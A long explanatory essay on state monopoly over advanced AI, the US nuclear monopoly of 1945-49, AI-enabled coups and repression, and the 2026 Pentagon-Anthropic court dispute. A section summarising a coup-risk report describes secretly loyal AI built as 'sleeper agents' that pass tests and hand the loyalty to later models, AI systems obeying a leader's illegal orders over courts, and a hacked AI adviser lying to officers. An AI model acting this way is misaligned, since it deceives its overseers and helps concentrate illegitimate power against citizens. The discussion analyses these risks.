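# State monopoly over advanced AI and biotechnology, and the risk of war during a technological transition

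## What are the two fears, and where did they come from?

A state monopoly over a technology exists when one government has sole or first access to it and others cannot soon catch up. Since the 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nanotechnology have given two reasons to fear such a monopoly. The government that holds it may misuse it against its own citizens or other states. A rival that expects the monopoly may also start a war, with nuclear, cyber or biological weapons, to prevent it. Both fears concern "transformative" technologies, those that could change economic and military power as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

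Suppose that only one government has AI systems that can do the work of its soldiers, police and officials, and that its leaders cancel an election. A president who tried this in the twentieth century needed thousands of people to carry out the orders, and some of them might have refused. These leaders would need only the AI systems and the few people who instruct them.

Now suppose a rival state's intelligence service discovers the systems six months before they are complete. The rival's generals report that in six months their forces may be unable to resist any demand from the other side. The rival can bargain, speed up its own programme, try to steal the work, or bomb the data centres while that could still help. Nobody has misused the systems yet. The builder may mean well, but the rival cannot be sure of that, or of who will govern the builder's country in ten years.

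### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use much the same definitions and suggest that superintelligence might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". US officials now use "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general. The government that cancels its election would need something like AGI and robots to serve as soldiers, but not superintelligence.

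An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI first speeds up the work of human researchers, then does most of that work itself, and each generation of systems designs the next one faster. Better chips and more factories to make them could feed the same loop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the conclusion many people draw from this, which is that once the pace of research depends only on the best available AI, the leader's margin over everyone else can only grow.

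That conclusion depends largely on whether the leader can use its head start to do something the laggard cannot undo. Suppose two programmes each double their capability every month, and one starts three months late. The leader stays eight times as capable as the laggard. If better systems also shorten the doubling time, the ratio widens, but a laggard on the same path still reaches any given level three months after the leader did.

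A leader who could do so would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a lead would have to withstand rivals' nuclear weapons, among other things.

Sole access and first access differ mainly in how long they last. A government has sole access for as long as nobody else can build or steal the technology. With first access, it has a head start but expects others to get the technology later. Sole access to AI can suddenly become just a head start, because anyone who copies the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model.

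Misuse at home and coercion abroad also require different kinds of monopoly. A government needs a lead over other states to coerce them, but to repress its own citizens it needs a lead over those citizens, which it could have even if ten foreign governments had identical systems. Discussions often treat the two monopolies as one. For example, Amadori and colleagues quote a passage by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors in which a strategic monopoly leads both to "an unshakable totalitarian regime" and to new leverage abroad. One government could well have both kinds of monopoly, but a measure that prevents coercion abroad may do nothing to prevent repression at home.

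### The first statements of the argument

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom), stated the fear of misuse starkly in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that states have needed people as workers because their power depended on human labour. Machines that can copy themselves and machines that can think would end that need and remove one reason a brutal government has to keep its population alive.

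The fear of a race appeared in the same literature soon afterwards. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, a hostile Europe follows, and the United States starts late but picks up speed. All sides start military programmes, some of them secret. The scenario shows that people were thinking about power blocs racing for a general-purpose technology well before there was an evident AI race, though as fiction it is not evidence of how states behave.

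Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, brought both fears into one classification. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A lasting tyranny meets the second condition even if nobody dies. In his scenario, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The system arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, so the future reflects its owners' peculiar values. He also described a world government that halts progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom thought outcomes in which progress stops for good were much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave a repressive regime that controls superintelligence, and related outcomes in his classification, a "substantial probability".

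The same paper covers war, with nanotechnology as the example. Bostrom reported an argument that two roughly balanced rivals would face both arms race instability, where each side's best move is always to build more weapons, and crisis instability, where each side's best move in a confrontation is to strike first. Together, these would produce a build-up that continues until a crisis starts a war. The rivals in this argument are close to equal, whereas the small group with the first superintelligence is far ahead of everyone, so no single distribution of power is safe from both dangers.

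The economist Bryan Caplan asked how long a tyranny could last. In a draft extract, Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived: Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed the system that Mao had built. Caplan wanted to know whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck. He argued that the problem is succession, because a totalitarian state survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. But a state with freer neighbours falls behind unless it lets its future leaders see the outside world, and what they see demoralises them. Technology that solves the succession problem could therefore make totalitarianism last, and so could a world government, which would leave no outside world to see.

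In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly over the millennium, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. He admitted he was guessing, and said he had never lost sleep over the prospect that crusades against other dangers would end in totalitarianism. The estimate also covers every way a world totalitarian government could emerge, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a government with a lead in AI over the next decade or two.

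Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, where he focused his argument on the first project to pull ahead. He compared how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how long the second-best project lags behind the best. If the transition takes weeks, a leader with a lead of several months finishes before anyone else has begun, but if it takes decades, the same lead hardly matters and several powers arrive more or less together. Either outcome is possible for transitions of intermediate length. Much of the later disagreement about monopoly is about the length of the transition and the size of the lead.

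History gives some support to people who expect several powers to develop the technology at about the same time. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* concedes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always at least a few, and they kept each other in check. A sceptic in the same piece adds that a would-be hegemon must out-innovate the rest of the world combined. The piece replies that a superintelligence could do that after an intelligence explosion, which is fair but assumes the explosion happens. A more modest reply is that a leader who reads everything others publish and hides its own results does not have to out-innovate them all together. The size of its advantage would depend on how well it keeps secrets.

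### Why a cure for one fear can feed the other

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives a reason to hesitate before countering monopoly by letting more parties have the technology. He imagines a cheap device that lets a non-expert redesign any organism. One buyer uses it to make an exceptionally cute and long-lived kitten, while another makes a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. With enough buyers, somebody will want to make the virus. Bostrom made the related point that once many parties share a secret or a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard, so a decision to spread it is difficult to reverse.

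Bostrom's own proposals lean towards control. He hoped that most nations would accept regulation of dangerous nanotechnology, but if persuasion failed he favoured force, including a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign state. In the extreme case he described, a country's mere decision to go ahead without enough regulation would count as an act of aggression. He required that the danger be existential and the force no greater than necessary, but the attacking state decides whether those conditions hold. The rival in the six-month case could sincerely make the same argument about the other side's AI programme.

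Bostrom later wrote that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of such dangers, in a passage that a reader quotes in reply to the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. Caplan had already argued the opposite in a chapter carried by Econlib, writing that people who want the world to unite against catastrophe should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". Bostrom accepts, as the same reader points out, that surveillance and global governance bring a grave risk of tyranny. The two men largely agree on the facts, but disagree about whether it is more likely that somebody uses a technology of mass destruction because no authority could stop them, or that an authority strong enough to stop everyone becomes tyrannical and cannot be removed.

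A single leader might at least end the race between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world has to get there first. In the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal once it becomes clear that the United States will win. They would accept rules against the further spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But the prospect of losing that makes a rival willing to sign also makes an attack tempting. The plan works if the offer comes early enough and rivals believe it, but they may doubt the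 promises of a state that will soon be able to ignore them.

The two fears do conflict, but the conflict is easy to overstate because "spreading" a capability can mean giving it to a country's courts and legislature, to a rival government, or to anyone with a laptop. Only giving it to anyone with a laptop puts Huemer's virus within everyone's reach, and giving it to courts and the legislature may do a good deal to curb misuse at home.

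### How near the transition is

Until recently, people treated this as a problem for the distant future. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering for new AI.

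METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In September 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear right answers, and success at them does not show that a system could run a ministry or a war.

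The sceptics mainly argue that even brilliant ideas have to be procured, produced and fitted into existing practice, which may hold back economic acceleration however capable the AI is. Military officials make a similar point in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, said in an interview for the paper that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on assimilation. None of the interviewees were confident they could predict the outcome. The retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

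There is also a broad group of experts who expect AI to take over a large share of human work without producing any weapon that lets one power prevail over all the others. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". If it is right, no power can gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, but a government could still use AI against its own people, since that doesn't require defeating foreign armies.

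The danger of war might not shrink as much, because leaders act on what they believe about a lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

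## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the only modern case of a single state having a revolutionary weapon to itself. After Nagasaki, the United States did not drop another atomic bomb or conquer anyone by threatening to drop one, so this is the best historical support for the hope that a government with a lead in AI would restrain itself.

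The United States showed restraint only after it had used the weapon twice. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross 2026) reviews a book in which Wellerstein, a historian, argues that President Harry Truman inherited a project that largely ran itself, and that nobody seriously debated whether to drop the bomb. Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city, and the bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day he stopped the atomic bombing and reserved for himself the power to order any more. Historians still disagree about Truman's role, but if Wellerstein is right, officials in charge of a new weapon can put it into use because they expect to use it, before the head of government properly understands what it does.

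### The arsenal

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official count | Total yield, official (megatons) | Gartner's count |
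|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

It is unclear why the counts differ, but by either count the United States had no more than about a hundred bombs until the last year of its monopoly. Many were not ready to drop. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The Army Air Forces had calculated in September 1945 that they needed at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to cripple an enemy at the start of a war. By the official count, the United States did not have 123 until 1949.

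Even that number would not have guaranteed victory over the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. They thought it could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet government surrender or keep its armies out of Western Europe. In a 1950 assessment reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they believed those armies could overrun all of Western Europe except possibly Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia.

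### Bargaining and the Berlin blockade

The United States got little from its monopoly in negotiations over Europe. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, traces the basic division of the continent to the Potsdam Conference of July 1945, before Hiroshima. Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted there that the Soviet Union would dominate the areas its armies occupied, but intended to keep it out of the rest. Communist governments still tightened their hold on Eastern Europe during the American monopoly. The Western powers kept control of Western Europe, but this is weak evidence for the bomb's influence, since in Trachtenberg's view neither side would have risked war to take the other's half of the continent.

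The hardest test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. The monopoly had not deterred the blockade. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent had not been modified to carry them. That month he also refused to give the military custody of the bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost eleven months, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

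It is hard to say how much the bomb contributed to this. Soviet forces could have ended the airlift by shooting down transports, and fear of atomic war may be why they didn't. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to avoid war, including that their country was still recovering from one that had killed more than twenty million of its people. The most likely interpretation is that the monopoly limited how far Stalin would go once the crisis had begun.

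The United States could have issued an explicit ultimatum. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, admits that the country "is not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. It describes an atomic attack as a powerful blow that might open the way to victory in a long war. An ultimatum would have committed the United States to that war if the Soviet leaders refused.

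### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious American proposal was to give up the monopoly under certain conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium, run or license nuclear work, and inspect every country for violations. Baruch added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

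Each side had serious reasons to object to the other's order of steps. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its main counterweight to the Soviet armies in return for a promise it could not check. By 1950 the National Security Council feared that any agreement on atomic energy alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, and wanted limits on conventional forces as well.

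Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports several explanations for the failure: growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. American conduct gave some grounds for that suspicion. In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, stopped waiting for legislation and began long-range weapons planning, though he knew this would partly commit any future control body (*The Sandia Pioneers*, American Diplomacy, 2002). The United States then tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. According to Ross, Wellerstein counts supporting the testing and choosing Baruch among Truman's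 mistakes.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that left him without one. Still, the failure is a warning for Aschenbrenner's proposed AI deal with rivals, which would also depend on their trusting the side that is ahead.

### The case for preventive war

The most direct way to keep the monopoly was to use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control while they alone had the bomb, and threaten war if it refused. He expected the threat to be enough. If the Soviet Union had still refused, the West would have had to back down or fight the kind of war that Harmon's committee described.

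Some American officers and officials favoured starting a war, and said so most openly after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

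The timing makes sense because preventive war appeals to a state that expects its enemy to be stronger later. After the Soviet test in August 1949, the National Security Council expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack that the United States might not survive without much larger forces and defences. There had been less urgency before the test. It came far sooner than Washington expected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations history *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. A month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Some of the apparent restraint of the monopoly years may have come from overestimating how long the monopoly would last.

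NSC-68 lists war as one of four courses open to the United States and rejects it on practical and moral grounds. It estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would damage the country morally. Only the practical objection would weaken as the American arsenal grew, and the paper does not show which considerations would have prevailed if the practical and moral ones had conflicted.

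The United States rejected preventive war but still sought to change the status quo. Trachtenberg argues that the NSC-68 strategy was aggressive because it aimed to build such a preponderance of power that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a shot being fired. Paul Nitze, the paper's main drafter, was prepared to run a greater risk of general war to achieve this. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Truman approved the paper only after the Korean War broke out. The build-up then took two years to change the military balance. By that time Truman's administration was about to leave office, and its successor settled for a defensive strategy.

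### The monopoly at home

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved control of the bomb from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also made information about the design and production of atomic weapons secret by default, so nobody could lawfully discuss a fact until an official had released it. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that a particular document needs protection.

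Civilian control therefore came with very little public scrutiny. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's principal author, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. He considered the question of disclosing the number fundamental to democratic government, according to FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government kept the total for 1949 secret until 1993. Earlier, a committee working under a directive from Groves, quoted in *Security Classification of Information*, had not believed that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term.

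Secrecy also hid abuse. In 1994 President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported the following year that doctors working with the bomb programme had injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. The doctors wanted to learn how the body retains plutonium, and apparently told none of the patients what they were being given. The committee also found that officials had kept records of human experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, when national security did not require it. Secrecy was not the only cause of the abuse, since researchers carried out other unethical experiments openly and published the results. But it kept the plutonium patients and their families from finding out what had been done, even though the United States had elections, independent courts and a free press.

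The experiments had far fewer victims than a totalitarian state, and a later government did investigate them. *Responsible Openness*, a review of secrecy at the Department of Energy, lists the experiments among the subjects on which the department eventually released records, but the investigation and the records came too late for most of the patients.

### Values, weakness or fear

Three explanations for American restraint fit the record. Truman detested the bomb and, in Wellerstein's account, fought to keep it under his own control so that nobody would use it again. The arsenal was also too small to win a war quickly, and the Soviet armies could have seized Western Europe in retaliation.

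Nitze later gave a version of the explanation based on values. *Preponderance Lost*, another chapter of his biography, quotes him as saying in 1966 that the monopoly had been stable because the Soviet Union was on the political offensive and the United States was not. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper he drafted in 1950, which called for forcing the Soviet Union back.

The Korean War is a better test of whether values or a shortage of bombs explains American restraint. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs by the official count, and North Korea and China had none. Truman still did not use one, so a shortage cannot be the whole explanation. This is some evidence that values restrained him, but it is not conclusive, because by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated for its allies with its own bombs as well as its armies in Europe.

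If the United States held back mainly because it had few bombs, a similar shortage may not restrain a government with advanced AI for long, because AI is much easier to copy than a bomb. Every bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium from enormous plants, and the official count of American bombs took four years to rise from 2 to 170. A government with a powerful AI model could run copies on all its suitable computers and use them for cyberattacks or surveillance within days, though building robots and factories would take longer.

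A stolen model is also quicker to use than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies stole bomb designs during the war, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and processing plants, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only computers.

If fear was the main restraint, it should be stronger now, because today's great powers have nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none in 1945. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a rival that can destroy some of the invader's cities.

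The largest difference between the bomb and advanced AI may be civilian use. The United States could leave its bombs in storage, in the custody of a small commission, with little harm to its economy. A government that left advanced AI unused would give up economic growth, medical advances and much else. Private companies also build most of the leading AI systems, whereas the bomb was a state project from early on. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that nuclear programmes have infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors of the kind Baruch wanted would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. The bomb was also useless for policing a population, so American restraint with it is poor evidence of how governments would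 use AI at home.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because we can learn from a nuclear policy that failed, or from a clear reason why it would fail for AI. But she also cites a warning from two researchers, Zaidi and Dafoe, that this is a sample of one. The American case shows that a state can hold and lose such a monopoly without a great-power war, but not how often that would happen or what Stalin would have done if he had held the monopoly instead. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an article on nuclear weapons in American strategy, concedes that the leading theories and histories still do not fully explain the choices American leaders made. This makes it difficult to predict whether another government in the same position would hold back.

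## How could a government use advanced AI against its own citizens?

Advanced AI could help a government repress its citizens by replacing the soldiers, police, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Repression can require a great many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million, and even more informants. Any of them could work slowly or warn the victims.

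Soldiers and police can stop even an elected president by refusing orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators still got into the building and voted to lift martial law within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

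### How coups succeed and fail

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe them, the coup succeeds. This helps explain why a few battalions can take over a country whose army is many times larger, and why generals succeed more often than junior officers.

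A coup can fail by the same logic. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters forced a presenter on state television to announce that they had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and told people to go into the streets. Officers who might have joined the winning side could see that the plotters had not won.

A head of state who wants to seize more power starts in a better position than these plotters because officers are used to obeying him. His main difficulty is that he must eventually give a plainly illegal order without knowing how many people will carry it out.

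### What AI would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove that difficulty. It assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such robots do not yet exist. The report describes how coups could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

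The most direct route is a workforce of AI systems that carry out one person's instructions, even when the law or other officials forbid it. Developers would be under pressure to build systems that obey the law, so this would not happen by default. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army is buying robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival state, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

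Someone who controls an AI developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests while serving their aims. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a behavior until a particular trigger appears. Forethought considers present-day versions crude and easy to discover, and inserting one into a major model would take a lot of work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI took over the research, fewer people would be there to notice. An executive could order each generation of systems to build the same loyalty into the next, and an army could eventually buy a system with that loyalty. A government official could arrange this too, but a system secretly loyal to a company's chief executive would threaten the government itself.

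The third danger is that a few people get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI progress speeds up, a few months could become a very large lead. Senior officials could demand unrestricted access on national security grounds while everyone else got a limited version or nothing. They could use the AI to plan election campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution or hack the army's robots. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, but this relies on the large assumption that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

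Exclusive access could also solve the plotters' coordination problem. In another of the report's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The adviser replaces the radio station, except that each officer hears the news privately from a source he trusts. Officers who used different advisers, or telephoned each other, would be harder to fool.

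### An elected leader and a court order

Suppose a newly elected president buys AI systems for the police and intelligence services, citing a foreign threat. The systems read intercepted messages, draft warrants and plan arrests, and drones and robots gradually take over patrols. All the purchases are lawful, and the legislature funds them because the technology costs less than staff. The contracts require the systems to obey both the law and the president.

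The president then starts using powers that his predecessors rarely used because they lacked the staff. AI systems search the tax returns, permits and old social media posts of every donor to the opposition, and prosecutors charge the donors with any violations that turn up. Each case may be legally sound, but choosing targets by their politics is an abuse of power. Few human officials are left who could notice the pattern and leak it.

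The opposition sues, and the highest court orders the government to end the programme and release the people it has detained. Courts have few officers of their own and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. The president says the court has exceeded its authority, and his lawyers write an opinion supporting him. The AI systems now have contradictory orders from the court and the president. If their developers trained them to accept the executive's reading of the law, the systems continue the programme.

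If a president ordered the police to defy a court, thousands of human officers would each have to decide whether to obey, and some would side with the court. Copies of a single AI model would mostly make the same decision. This could also work against the president. If the developers had trained the model to obey courts, the whole force might stop at once. Automation replaces the officers' many decisions with one design decision, made years earlier, that the public may never have heard about.

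The legislature can still vote to remove the president, but the vote has little effect unless the security forces treat him as a private citizen. Strikes hurt him only as long as the government needs the strikers' work. The army may still have human units that could oppose him, but their commanders would have to find out whether other commanders would join them, and the police systems may be reading their messages. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the security forces he has automated before the court rules. If half of the police are still human, he faces the same problem as Yoon.

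### The evidence from present-day AI

So far, AI has mostly helped officers repress people rather than replaced the officers. Some of the best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined nearly three million government procurement contracts with records of protests and other unrest from news reports, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

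To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition technology, which suggests that the technology suppresses protest. But places that buy it may also police more harshly in other ways, and records based on news reports miss protests that censors keep out of the news. The economists also found that firms with government contracts later produced about 50% more software, including products for commercial customers, so repression may have helped the industry grow.

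Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), also about China, gives a reason better surveillance could leave ordinary people worse off. A government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content. If surveillance lets it identify them, it may arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu found that digital surveillance was associated with more arrests of activists and fewer public goods.

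Newer AI models can also read and summarise text, work that analysts used to do. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. The request is evidence that officials want such systems, but it doesn't show that the systems work. No government has yet replaced most of its police force with AI, so nobody has measured the effects.

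### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went to court after disagreeing about whether a supplier may restrict how the government uses its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

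In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

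Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

Anthropic argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, supported the company's position on surveillance in a brief that described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect.

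The government argued that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the group's brief supporting the government. The brief argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The democratic argument is serious, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives and voters cannot remove them. The Pentagon's demand for access to all lawful uses is also not evidence that it was planning mass surveillance.

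The two designations led to cases in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's written justification, a four-page memo, relied on the claim that Anthropic might interfere with models already in use, but undisputed evidence showed that the company had no way to do so. Lin struck down one designation and, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), made permanent her temporary March order against the government's measures.

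The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

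The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

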